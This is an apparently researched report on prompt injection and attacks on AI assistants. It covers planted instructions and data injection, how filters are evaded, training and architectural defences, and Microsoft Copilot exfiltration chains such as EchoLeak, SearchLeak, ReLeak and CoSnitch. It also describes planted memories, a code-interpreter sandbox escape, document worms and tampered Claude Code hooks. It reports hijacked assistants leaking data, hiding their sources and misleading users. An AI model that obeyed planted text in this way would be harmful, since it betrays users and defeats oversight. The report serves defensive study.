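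The percentages come from old or small models, so they are a poor guide to current products. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 trials with similar pages, although Rahman and Kim could not tell which part of the product stopped the attacks.

In a more useful test, Rahman and Kim deleted the confidentiality rule to see whether it had been making GPT-4o refuse, with clever wording overcoming the refusal. Deleting it had almost no effect. If the rule had been blocking the openly worded attacks, some of them should now have worked, but their success rate stayed at 0%. The rate for the reworded family rose from 31.9% to 38.1%, a smaller change than the difference between two runs of the same test with the rule in place (31.9% and 40%). Rahman and Kim conclude that the model treated the planted step as part of its task and followed it like any other instruction.

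That conclusion is probably right, but deleting a written rule does not remove caution the model learned in training. GPT-4o still ignored the openly worded attacks. Pages that called the secret a credential also failed, which suggests that certain words trigger this caution.

The result should worry any operator who relies on a sentence in the system instructions. A stricter rule that forbade sending the secret "in any form" stopped the reworded attacks across 120 trials. When the researchers removed that phrase but kept a list of specific forbidden actions, 48.8% of the attacks worked.

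### What a filter for commands misses

Many products use a filter to check incoming text for planted commands. Such a filter can work when it is given an exact description of the attack. Rahman and Kim asked a separate model to find instructions to disclose or transmit a secret, and it flagged all 80 pages they gave it from the reworded family and none of the clean ones. A filter with a less exact description may do worse. He et al. got an instruction past one published filter, PromptArmor, by presenting the theft as company procedure.

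Other attacks are harder for the filter to detect because the attacker plants false information instead of a command. Choi and colleagues, whose forged email was described earlier, call this agent data injection. Their notation, slightly simplified, shows how the two kinds of attack differ. *I* is the instructions; *T* is the data that an assistant has reason to trust, such as a sender's address; *D* is the untrusted data, such as the body of an email; and *X* is the attacker's text. In both attacks, *X* arrives inside *D*.

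- Injected instructions: the model responds to (*I*, *T*, *D* + *X*) almost as if it had received (*I* + *X*, *T*, *D*).
- Injected data: the model responds to (*I*, *T*, *D* + *X*) almost as if it had received (*I*, *T* + *X*, *D*).

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommends. An attacker posts a comment containing text that looks like a separate comment from the maintainer. The agent tries to do what the developer asked but applies the attacker's fix. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on three commercial coding agents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the flaws the researchers reported.

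In a simulated office environment, only 0.2% of injected instructions succeeded against an agent running on GPT-5.2, even without any added defence, compared with 49.1% of data injections. The filter Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 326 of 935 injected instructions and none of 108 data injections. A check that compares the agent's actions with the user's request missed 94 of the 108, because the actions did match the request.

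A company can steer an assistant toward its product without giving it false information. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a provider who controls only the text attached to its own product. The provider keeps the product facts accurate but adds general directions to keep the product in focus, connect it to the user's needs and offer help with setting it up. The provider knows nothing about the user, but the assistant can draw on the user's preferences and history to argue for the product. The assistant gains no new permissions, and the user makes the final choice.

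Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the assistant, three simulated environments and six models playing the users. The share of cases in which the user chose the provider's product rose by an average of 77.4 percentage points in the first environment (from 9.5% to 86.9%), 47.0 in the second and 33.7 in the third. When GPT-5 also played the user in the first environment, an instruction to favour the product raised the share from 11.8% to 43.8%, and adding the instruction to connect the product to the user's circumstances raised it to 79.9%. Real people may be harder to convince than simulated ones. All the products met the user's basic requirements, so the study doesn't show that an assistant could sell someone a product that plainly wouldn't work for them.

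The provider's text contains instructions, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether a filter would catch them. A filter designed to detect theft or attempts to override the user would probably miss them, because advice about presenting a product resembles ordinary product documentation. A filter strict enough to block all such advice would also block much of what the assistant needs to read. Checking the assistant's actions is no easier, because the user asked for a product recommendation.

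### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers have a reliable fix for SQL injection, an older attack on databases, so one might hope for a similar fix for hidden instructions. Suppose a shop's website builds a database query by pasting in whatever a customer types as a name. An attacker can type SQL, the language of database queries, and the database will run it. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer gives the database a complete query with a gap for the name, and the database treats anything in the gap as a name, even if it looks like SQL.

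*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) places the two attacks in the same family of flaws, which arise when one channel carries commands and data with no boundary between them. Willison drew the same parallel in 2022, when he named prompt injection.

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless calls the comparison dangerous, because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent fix. Parameterised queries work because a database handles instructions and data differently. An "inherently confusable" model makes no such distinction, and David C sees labelling and training as attempts to add one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and warns against blocking known phrases because an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways.

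Databases and models also differ in how strictly they read punctuation. An attack on a database has to use the exact characters that the database recognises, so a programmer can neutralise those characters. Models are less strict, as the forged email showed, so Choi and colleagues had to strip out everything that might pass for punctuation. That cut the attacks' success rate on one common data format to 3% or less. It also cut the models' accuracy on normal questions from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses and file names use the same characters.

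A database should never run a customer's name as SQL, but users often ask assistants to act on what they read. In an example from He and colleagues, a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file. If other people can edit the file, they can direct the agent without tricking it, because the user has told it to do what the file says.

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) prefer a comparison with buffer overflows, in which an attacker gets a computer to run data in its memory as code. No single measure ended those attacks, and engineers spent roughly three decades adding protections to processors, operating systems and programming languages. This comparison is better for planning a budget because it suggests years of partial measures. The history of SQL injection is only partly reassuring. David C notes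 that the attacks, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

### What training and architecture can change

Training has already done a lot to protect assistants from injected instructions, and some researchers expect better training to solve the problem. Choi and colleagues credit training for the 0.2% success rate of injected instructions against GPT-5.2. But that rate comes from fixed attacks in a public benchmark, and adaptive attackers do much better. SecAlign, a published training method, teaches a model to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions. In Rahman and Kim's tests, a model trained this way resisted a standard injection in all 20 trials, but leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials with the reworded family.

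Pant and colleagues offer a proof that training alone cannot give a guarantee. Suppose someone tries to tell from a model's internal state whether a piece of text came from a trusted source, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Even the best possible method will be wrong with probability

½ × (1 − *d*)

where *d* measures how far apart the internal states for trusted and untrusted text are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. At *d* = 0.9 the error is 5%, and it disappears only when there is no overlap at all. Some overlap is certain when the text enters the model, because system instructions and emails share words such as "you" and "should", and the model initially represents a word in the same way wherever it comes from. For the later states that determine the model's actions, the authors assume an overlap and do not prove it. The measurements by Ye and colleagues make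 the assumption plausible. The proof also doesn't show how often attacks will succeed, and a model without a guarantee could still be very hard to fool.

Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude designs that enforce the separation of trusted and untrusted text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several such proposals, including parts of the context that a model could read but not take instructions from.

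Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a partial version in *Heads of Security*. A model has many attention heads, components that control how much each earlier token influences what comes next. The surrounding software labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format. Each head has gates that multiply its attention to each kind of token by a number between 0 and 1, learned in training. A head that helps the model follow instructions can learn to ignore untrusted tokens, while other heads still draw information from them. Because the software assigns the labels, an attacker cannot change them by imitating the user's style.

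The researchers trained another model to write attacks and kept the most successful result against each defence. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the strongest attack succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. The gates had little effect on the models' scores in ordinary tests. An earlier architectural defence, ASIDE, left its model barely able to use tools.

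These results weaken the claim that nobody can build a separation into a model, but the protection is still much weaker than that of a parameterised query. An attacker with full access to the model's internals still succeeded against the gates 50% of the time, though this took about three times as much computing power as attacking the undefended model. Shilov and colleagues themselves describe prompt injection as largely unsolved. The gates were also trained to suppress planted instructions, and there is no particular reason to expect them to stop false data.

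Even a perfect version would suit only tasks in which outside text is purely information. In an example from He and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read a web page and then email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it is not. The agent cannot do this task unless the page influences what it does. The operator can still decide, outside the model, whether the agent can email anyone else.

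## How a hijacked assistant leaks data, misleads its user and spreads the attack

Once an assistant has followed planted instructions, the damage depends on what it can open and where it can send the contents. Microsoft Copilot illustrates these stages well because researchers have broken it repeatedly since January 2025 and Microsoft has fixed it each time. All the Copilot attacks described here are demonstrations by researchers.

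Embrace The Red puts the number of products called Copilot at more than 80, and two of them matter most here. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, searches the mail, files and chats that an employee can open. Copilot Personal, the consumer version, can read accounts that its user connects, such as Gmail.

### How data leaves a conversation

Stolen text usually leaves Copilot inside a web address, and any computer that requests that address sends the text to the attacker's server. What a defender can see depends on which computer makes the request.

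| Way out | What sets it off | What the customer's network can see |
|---|---|---|
| A link in the answer | The user clicks it | A connection to the attacker's server |
| An image, font or preview | The browser loads it automatically | The same connection, without a click |
| An image relayed by one of the vendor's services | The browser asks the vendor's server, which contacts the attacker's | Only a connection to the vendor |
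| A web page, file or program that the vendor's servers handle | The assistant opens the page, a background process reads the file, or the program runs | No connection to the attacker |

A website can restrict automatic loading with a content security policy, a list of addresses from which the browser may load images, fonts and other files. The policy applies only to the browser, so an attacker can get around it if a server on the list will fetch any address it receives.

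### EchoLeak: from one click to none

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found they could take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email, and they reported the flaw to Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

The employee did not have to open the email, because Copilot would retrieve it while gathering material for an answer. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes a long email with sections on several workplace subjects, so that many questions would bring it up. Everything else in Copilot's context could then leak, including internal documents and earlier parts of the chat.

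The researchers built several versions of the attack, each requiring less action from the employee than the last. In the first, Copilot's answer contained a link with the stolen text in its address, and the employee had to click it. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites but overlooked some valid ways of writing them. The next version used an image, which a browser loads without a click. The content security policy blocked the attacker's server but allowed SharePoint. A SharePoint service would fetch the outside address if the employee first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams service would fetch it without an invitation, so in the final version the employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question.

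The email also got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions, because it read like a message to the employee and never mentioned AI. Another instruction made Copilot leave the email out of its references, so an employee puzzled by a strange answer would not have seen its source.

Ravia calls the central flaw an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation makes the model use internal data without the user's explicit consent. It is a version of Hardy's confused deputy problem.

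Microsoft had fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, by the time Aim published the details in June 2025. As far as the researchers knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but does not describe the fix. The phrase "real-world" in the full title of *EchoLeak*, a later case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), means that the product was in everyday use, not that anyone attacked a customer.

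Leaks through images were already known. The researcher behind Embrace The Red had reported one in Bing Chat in 2023, and Microsoft was the first vendor to fix the problem. EchoLeak was new mainly because the employee no longer had to point the assistant at a malicious page or file.

### A preview that loads a font

Copirate 365, the attack in which a shared Word document made Copilot leak a private email, sent the data out by a different route. It used a new Copilot feature that displays web pages inside the chat. Microsoft had anticipated some of the danger. The feature removed ordinary image tags and showed the page's code by default, so the user had to switch to the preview to see the page.

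Embrace The Red found a way around both precautions. The preview would still load a font from an outside server, and the planted text could get Copilot to open the preview itself. The same method could have leaked any email, Teams message or file the user could access.

Word, Excel and SharePoint each had a different content security policy, so protection was uneven. Some of the policies allowed a long list of addresses, including some that Microsoft's customers could control. An administrator who had tested Copilot in one application would have learned little about its protection in the others.

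Microsoft took 140 days to close the flaw. It reproduced the attack on 12 November 2025 but did not begin rolling out a fix until 25 February 2026.

### Bing as a relay, twice

In June 2026 Okemwa (2026), in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, reported on another flaw. The "attackers" were researchers at the security company Varonis, who named the attack SearchLeak, and the flaw was CVE-2026-42824. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a chain of three weaknesses in the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot:

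1. The employee clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot treats text inside the link as the employee's own request and searches the mailbox.
2. Copilot's answer includes an image whose address contains what it found. Microsoft's protection turned such images into harmless text, but only when the answer was complete, and the browser loaded the image while the answer was still arriving.
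3. The image address leads to Bing, which the content security policy allows. Bing's image search then contacts the attacker's server to fetch the picture and delivers the stolen text.

The accessible data included email, calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. Email often contains one-time login codes, so a single leaked subject line might let an intruder into another account.

Unlike a hidden instruction in an email, the attacker's text in the first step entered as the user's request. Even a model that could perfectly tell a user from a web page would therefore have obeyed it. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes an earlier attack in which Varonis used the same entry point against the consumer version.

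Published severity ratings for SearchLeak differ. Varonis says Microsoft rated it critical. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, or medium, because the user has to click a link. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, assuming that no user interaction was needed. The need for a click is a weak safeguard, since the link leads to Microsoft and anti-phishing tools tend to let it through.

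Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak on its own servers by the time Varonis published on 15 June, though Varonis does not say when it reported the flaw to Microsoft. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, an advisory from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, mentions no reports of active exploitation.

Within weeks, Microsoft received reports of another leak through Bing. The team that found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, reported three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Simonovich (2026) made them public in *ReLeak* on 3 December. All three began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question.

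In the Copilot flaw CVE-2026-124115, the browser loaded an image from Copilot's answer and Microsoft's servers passed the stolen data on. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) compares this route to SearchLeak's, except that SearchLeak needed a click. Microsoft fixed the new flaw on 15 November. Bing could still relay stolen data after whatever changes Microsoft made in June. It had also been on the list of permitted addresses that Ravia published with EchoLeak in 2025.

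### Requests that the customer's network never sees

The other two ReLeak attacks did not need the user's browser to deliver the data. In one of them, CVE-2026-124132, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with the stolen text embedded in a link. The data left when Microsoft's background processing later accessed the file, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Antipov reports that in Cato's tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 11 November.

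The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic enters or leaves it. The researchers broke that isolation and sent data straight to an outside server. The severity score of this flaw, CVE-2026-78501, was raised from 7.4 to 8.6. Microsoft fixed it on 17 September, before the other flaws. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

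Copilot Personal, the consumer version, had a comparable problem. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a link that made it run an attacker's request as soon as the page loaded. The user had to click the link, but closing the tab afterwards did not stop the request. Copilot could search any Gmail, Google Drive, calendar or OneDrive account that the user had connected, and in one test it retrieved an email containing a password. Copilot opens a web page whenever a user asks for a summary of it, and the attack used this ability to send the data out by having Copilot open an address that contained the stolen text.

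Varonis learned from Copilot how to build the link. The researchers kept asking Copilot why such a link could not work, and its explanations revealed an undocumented setting that made it work. Cato also used AI, with agents that wrote test cases for ReLeak, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. If attackers can search for flaws in the same way, a repair that takes months gives them more time to find the same flaw.

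Varonis reported CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* gives its severity as 8.8 and says Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers without explaining the fix. The flaw was in the consumer version of Copilot, but an employee who has connected a work account to that version puts the employer's data within an attacker's reach.

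These differences limit what an administrator can detect. After SearchLeak, ThaiCERT advised looking for unusual Copilot search links and abnormal connections to Bing's image service. Those checks could have revealed SearchLeak, because the employee's browser contacted Bing. They would not have revealed the ReLeak attacks that used files and code, because the request to the attacker came from Microsoft's systems. Only Microsoft's records could show that request.

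### Whether anyone attacked real victims

Cato's researchers built the ReLeak attacks and reported them to Microsoft. When they published, they knew of no affected customers or real attacks. On 5 December 2026, the news site TechRadar covered ReLeak in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The rest of the headline describes a "new ReLeak campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but there is no evidence of a campaign.

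This assurance is weaker than proof that nobody was attacked. Faisal's article credits it to Microsoft in the subheading but to Cato in the text. The difference matters because Cato cannot see how Copilot behaved in other companies, whereas Microsoft could look for traces on its own servers. The assurance about EchoLeak came from Microsoft, while the one about CoSnitch came from Varonis, which had seen no sign of exploitation but, like Cato, had a limited view.

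A victim would also have had trouble noticing an attack. EchoLeak kept its email out of Copilot's references, and in the later cases much of the traffic went through Microsoft. No attack on a real victim is known for any of these flaws, but an attack before the fix could have gone unrecorded.

### Planted memories and delayed actions

The leaks described so far end with the conversation or soon after it, but a planted memory keeps working. In the Embrace The Red demonstration, the user uploaded a biography of Albert Einstein containing a hidden instruction and asked for a summary. Copilot returned a normal summary that ended by asking whether the information was helpful. If the user answered yes or no, Copilot saved a memory that the attacker had written.

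The question at the end made the attack more reliable because some controls allow an action only when the user seems to want it, and a reply from the user can look like consent. The attacker places an instruction in the context early and ties it to something the user is likely to type later, a technique the researcher calls delayed tool invocation. A user who looks back over the chat sees only a polite question and their answer.

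From then on, whenever the user pasted a password or code into a new conversation, Copilot opened a preview that leaked it. The only sign of the planted memory had been a small notice that Copilot had updated its memory. An attacker could also plant text that made Copilot delete memories, which could remove evidence of the attack.

Microsoft fixed the memory flaws in December 2025. The researcher thinks it probably did so by training the model further and blocking more suspicious input. Microsoft did not finish blocking data leaks through the preview until March 2026. During those three months, the known method of planting the memory no longer worked, but an attacker with another way to steer Copilot could still have used the preview to leak data.

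Varonis found another way to plant memories in the consumer version. When the user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, Copilot saved hidden text from the page to its memory. Changing the password, ending all sessions or re-enrolling the device did not remove the planted text. Those are the usual steps after an account break-in, so a response team that stops there may leave the user with an assistant that still follows the attacker's instructions.

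Other researchers have shown that an attacker can control an assistant live instead of relying on fixed instructions. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a malicious document that opened a two-way channel into a user's Copilot chat, so the attacker could send a prompt, read the answer and decide what to ask next. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a similar attack in which a malicious Skill, an add-on for Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent, fetched commands from an outside server and sent back mail, files and chat history.

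Live control of the assistant improves an attacker's chances because only the first document has to work without feedback. Once it does, the attacker can correct mistakes and search for valuable data without guessing in advance where it is.

### Documents that carry the attack onward

An assistant that can read and write documents can also spread the attack. The planted text includes an instruction to copy it into whatever the user is writing. When a colleague opens the new document with their own assistant, the process repeats. Software that spreads by copying itself is called a worm. Håkon Måløy demonstrated one in July 2026 with Word documents and Copilot.

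The ReLeak attack that used generated files shows that Copilot could supply one of the parts a worm needs. An email from outside the organisation caused Copilot to write a new Office document with content the attacker had chosen. That document leaked data but did not spread. For a worm to spread, the copied instructions would also have to survive editing, someone would have to share the file, and the next person's assistant would have to follow the instructions. If any of these steps usually fails, the worm dies out after a few copies.

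An attack that spreads can reach more data than a single email, because each new reader's assistant has different access. The clerk's assistant can open supplier contracts, and if the clerk's report goes to the finance director, the director's assistant can open the accounts. The attacker's text also gains credibility as employees pass it on. A rule based on Ravia's idea of scope would prevent text from outside the organisation from drawing on data inside it. The clerk's report would pass that test, because an employee created it, unless the software recorded that part of its content came from outside.

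Cleaning up is also harder. Deleting the original email does not remove the copies in reports, slides and spreadsheets, and a search for the attacker's address will miss any copy that reads as ordinary text.

### Phishing through the assistant's answer

An attacker may not need to take data automatically if they can persuade the user to hand it over. Suppose the wholesaler's clerk asks the assistant for a summary of today's email, and the summary ends with a notice that the clerk's password expires at five o'clock, followed by a link. The clerk has learned to distrust such notices from unknown senders, but this one comes from the assistant the employer provided, in the same tone as the rest of the summary. In September 2026, the security company Radware published work on this kind of phishing through Copilot and ChatGPT.

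EchoLeak had already shown that Copilot could display an attacker's link that it should have removed and leave the attacker's email out of its references. The trick relies on both, which together hide the clues that people learn to check, such as the sender's address and the warning that many companies add to outside mail. The company's mail filter may have examined the attacker's email, but it could not have examined the message that the clerk reads, because Copilot wrote that message afterwards.

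The clerk types the password into the attacker's page, so this attack does not need all three parts of the lethal trifecta: the assistant needs no access to private data and no automatic way to send anything out. A vendor that blocked every image, font and relay would still have to deal with links and with what the answer persuades people to do.

A hijacked assistant can also deceive its user by giving bad advice. Varonis planted a memory that made Copilot describe a known vulnerability as no risk. An administrator who asked Copilot which updates were urgent might then postpone the one that fixes that vulnerability. No data moves and no one clicks a link, so a security tool would have very little to detect.

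### What the fixes removed

Microsoft repaired these flaws in its own cloud, so customers had nothing to install. The same was true of another leak from 2026, and Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26164 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* lists no required customer action. Central repair protects everyone at once, including organisations that are slow to update, but it leaves customers with little to inspect.

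An attack chain fails when any necessary step is missing. According to Varonis, SearchLeak would have failed if the special link, the late clean-up or the relay had been missing. Embrace The Red considers the route by which data leaves the only part of the trifecta that a vendor can realistically control in Copilot. It therefore makes sense to block that route, but Microsoft needs another fix each time Copilot gains a feature that can contact a server. Faisal reports that, a year after EchoLeak, Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made".

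In the table, "probably" marks an inference from the reported flaw where the change itself is not described.

| Attack | Entry and user action | Reported and fixed | Link that the fix removed | Did the underlying weakness stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Unread email; an ordinary question | January 2025; by June 2025 | Not described | Yes: ReLeak began with an unread email too |
| Copirate 365, preview | Shared document; any message to Copilot | 16 October 2025; 5 March 2026 | Probably the loading of outside files in previews | Yes: later attacks found other ways out |
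| Copirate 365, memory | Uploaded document; a request for a summary and a short reply | Autumn 2025; December 2025 | Probably the planting step, through training and input filtering | Yes: memory stayed on by default, with no entries in the audit log |
| SearchLeak | Link to Microsoft; one click | Report date not given; by 15 June 2026 | Not described | Yes: Bing relayed data again in ReLeak |
| CoSnitch | Link to Copilot, or a web page for the planted memory; one click, or a request for a summary | December 2025; 18 August 2026 | Not described | Probably: page text and instructions still share one context |
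| ReLeak, code interpreter | Unread email; an ordinary question | July–August 2026; 17 September 2026 | Probably the gap in the sandbox's network isolation | Yes: the other two ReLeak attacks remained unfixed until November |
| ReLeak, generated files | Unread email; an ordinary question | July–August 2026; 11 November 2026 | Probably the background request to the attacker's server | Probably: the fix concerned the way out |
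| ReLeak, images | Unread email; an ordinary question | July–August 2026; 15 November 2026 | Probably the relay through Bing | Probably: the fix concerned the way out |

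## Checking coding assistants for tampered settings, extensions and packages

On 16 November 2026, Google reported that a suspected North Korean group, which it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, had used Claude Code to attack developers at cryptocurrency firms. The group edited settings files in the firms' code repositories so that Claude Code downloaded a backdoor named SOMBERMEME. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) describes multiple intrusions in North America and Europe. This is the clearest published case of a state-linked group using a victim's own assistant to deliver an attack.

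### From a fake recruiter to a colleague's machine

The attackers began on job sites, with fake recruiter profiles. CoinLab reports that the profile photos contained SynthID watermarks, hidden marks that identify an image as AI-generated. The "recruiters" sent their targets to fake meeting pages, which offered a diagnostic script to fix a technical problem. This trick, called ClickFix, relies on victims running the malicious code themselves. According to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026), the script launched further code, which Google thinks a language model probably wrote.

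The attackers then moved into the firms' internal repositories, where developers keep shared source code. They changed the file `.claude/settings.json`, and a later Claude Code session fetched the backdoor. They also named their GitHub access tokens after Microsoft Copilot so that an administrator reviewing the tokens would be less likely to notice them.

The spread to colleagues is partly an inference. Cornelißen (2026), in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration*, reasons that anyone who checked out the altered repository and opened Claude Code in it would have fetched the malware. That follows from how the file works, but the coverage doesn't give the number of infected colleagues, the names of the firms or the size of any theft.

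Reports also differ on what Google was unsure of. Reddy and EconoTimes use "suspected" for the group's link to North Korea, while CoinLab uses it for the group's link to these intrusions. Treating both links as tentative is safest.

MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE is also known as UNC1069 and MASAN (Bureau of AI, *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code*, 2026). Google found that in an earlier intrusion, the group's first backdoor brought in a downloader, which then installed a program that gave the attackers direct control of the machine.

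### Why the attackers needed no software flaw

Google found that the attackers changed the settings file and that starting Claude Code then triggered the download. Cornelißen supplies the likely mechanism, a hook. Google does not say which kind of hook the attackers used, and it published no indicators to help other firms look for SOMBERMEME. The attackers could instead have used Claude Code's setting for a credential helper, a program that supplies access keys, so a reviewer should check every setting that names a command.

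Hooks have ordinary uses, such as formatting code each time the assistant edits a file. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* explains that they make certain actions happen every time, without relying on the model to choose them. The attacks on Copilot required the model to follow the attacker's text, which better training could make less likely. But the surrounding software runs a malicious hook's command whatever the model does, so even a model that ignored every planted instruction would offer no protection.

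In its documentation, Anthropic tells teams to commit `.claude/settings.json` to the shared repository so that everyone who clones it gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. Someone with write access can therefore add a hook that runs a command on the machine of anyone who uses Claude Code in that repository.

Coding assistants have made an old problem easier to miss. Someone with write access could always have done something similar by altering a build script. But a build script runs when a developer builds the program, whereas a hook can run when a developer only wants to ask a question about the code. Reviewers who read every line of source code may also skip a settings file because they think it only holds personal preferences.

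Scanners that look for known vulnerabilities are little help against injected hooks because, as Phoenix Security points out, the hooks have no CVE to match. Even a fully updated copy of Claude Code will run a malicious hook.

### Earlier uses of the same method

Others had used hooks against developers months before Google's report. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* describes five packages whose names resembled those of popular packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Each hid the same 4.5 MB program in a `.claude` folder. The program ran when a developer installed the package, and a hook ran it again at the start of every Claude Code session in that project. SafeDep's *Claude Code Hook Backdoors* (2026) dates the discovery to 13 May 2026.

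In June a worm called Hades did the same on a larger scale. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) explains that the worm needed only one stolen GitHub token. With it, the worm added tampered settings for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code to every repository the victim could change. When another developer opened one of these repositories, the settings launched a program that stole credentials. The worm reached 73 of Microsoft's repositories that month.

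The criminal group TeamPCP followed the same pattern when it planted files for coding assistants. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that the group, which Google tracks as UNC6780, put the files in hidden folders, where they blended in with developers' ordinary clutter. SecurityBrief US adds that the group's malware created commands that ran automatically at startup or during a build. In September Google predicted that others would copy the group, partly because its malware was openly available. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE may have done so, but nothing published shows where it got the idea.

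### What a trust prompt protects

When a user starts an interactive session in a folder they have not trusted, Claude Code shows a dialog to confirm that they trust it. Anthropic says Claude Code normally saves the answer for that directory. This check helps a developer who has just downloaded a stranger's code, but it is much less useful against MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's method, because developers at the targeted firms had probably trusted their employer's repository long before. Claude Code also applies most changes to its settings, including hooks, without a restart, so a session that is already open may not be safe.

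Anthropic's settings page lists several items in a shared settings file that take effect only after the user trusts the folder: rules that allow actions without asking, extra directories, additional plugin sources and most environment variables. Hooks are not on the list, but Crosley, a developer who examined the loading order, says they load after the trust decision. An administrator can check this for an installed version by putting a harmless hook in an untrusted test folder and seeing whether it runs before or after the folder is trusted.

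Researchers found ways to make Claude Code run a project's code before the trust dialog appeared, and Anthropic fixed these flaws in December 2025. Crosley describes a later bug, from March, in which Claude Code read a project's settings before checking whether the project was trusted.

Automated runs leave a larger gap. In June 2026 Anthropic's documentation stated that Claude Code turned off trust verification, with one exception, when a script ran it without a person present. The current wording still ties the trust dialog to interactive sessions. A build server that uses Claude Code to review proposed changes may open a stranger's settings with nobody to refuse them.

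The equivalent check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, is off by default, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. VS Code opens unfamiliar folders in a Restricted Mode that limits what code can run, and Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* advises users to leave a folder in that mode when in doubt.

People often mark a code folder as trusted for a harmless reason. The Security Alliance, a group that helps victims of cryptocurrency theft, heard from three people in one month who had lost significant sums to attackers posing as recruiters and business contacts. Each had marked the folder as trusted in VS Code so that they or an AI tool could read the code, and none had run the malicious code directly. The Security Alliance attributes these attacks to North Korea with high confidence. Microsoft (2026) found the same method in a campaign against developers, in which some repositories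 ran code as soon as someone opened and trusted them. Developers who want to inspect suspicious code should read it on the hosting site or in a plain text viewer, since asking a coding assistant to inspect it may start the attack.

### What an administrator can enforce

An organisation can deploy managed settings, which developers cannot override with their own settings files or a repository's. Anthropic's example file turns off bypass mode, in which Claude Code acts without asking, and makes the tool ignore permission rules from any other source. An administrator can also set a minimum version, which is worth doing because a repository's settings could switch bypass mode on before version 2.1.257.

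A malicious hook in a repository can still run alongside an organisation's managed hooks, because Claude Code combines many lists from different settings files. Another managed setting, `allowManagedHooksOnly`, blocks hooks from repositories and users' personal files. It also blocks the useful hooks in those places, so the administrator has to collect them and distribute them centrally. That extra work seems reasonable for a firm that holds other people's money.

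Three details can leave a policy without effect:

- If an organisation delivers managed settings in more than one way, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source and ignores most of the others without a warning.
- Sessions in Anthropic's cloud do not read a policy stored on the developer's laptop.
- A session that someone has left open for weeks may lag behind a change.

The `/status` command shows which managed source is in effect, so an administrator should run it on a few machines after every change. It also lists the settings files that loaded, but it doesn't show which file supplied a particular setting.

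Claude Code can also run a hook whenever it detects a change to a settings file. An administrator could use this to log changes on developers' machines, provided the log is stored where an intruder on the machine cannot erase it. When an administrator sends a new hook from Anthropic's console, an interactive session waits for the developer to accept it. This check is stricter than the one for a changed hook in a project file the developer already trusts.

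### When the assistant itself is the malware

Reviewing a repository cannot protect a developer whose copy of the assistant is malicious. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, distributed a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about eleven hours. According to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026), investigators traced the tampering to a compromise of the marketplace. Cursor estimated that at most 5,000 users had installed the tampered version.

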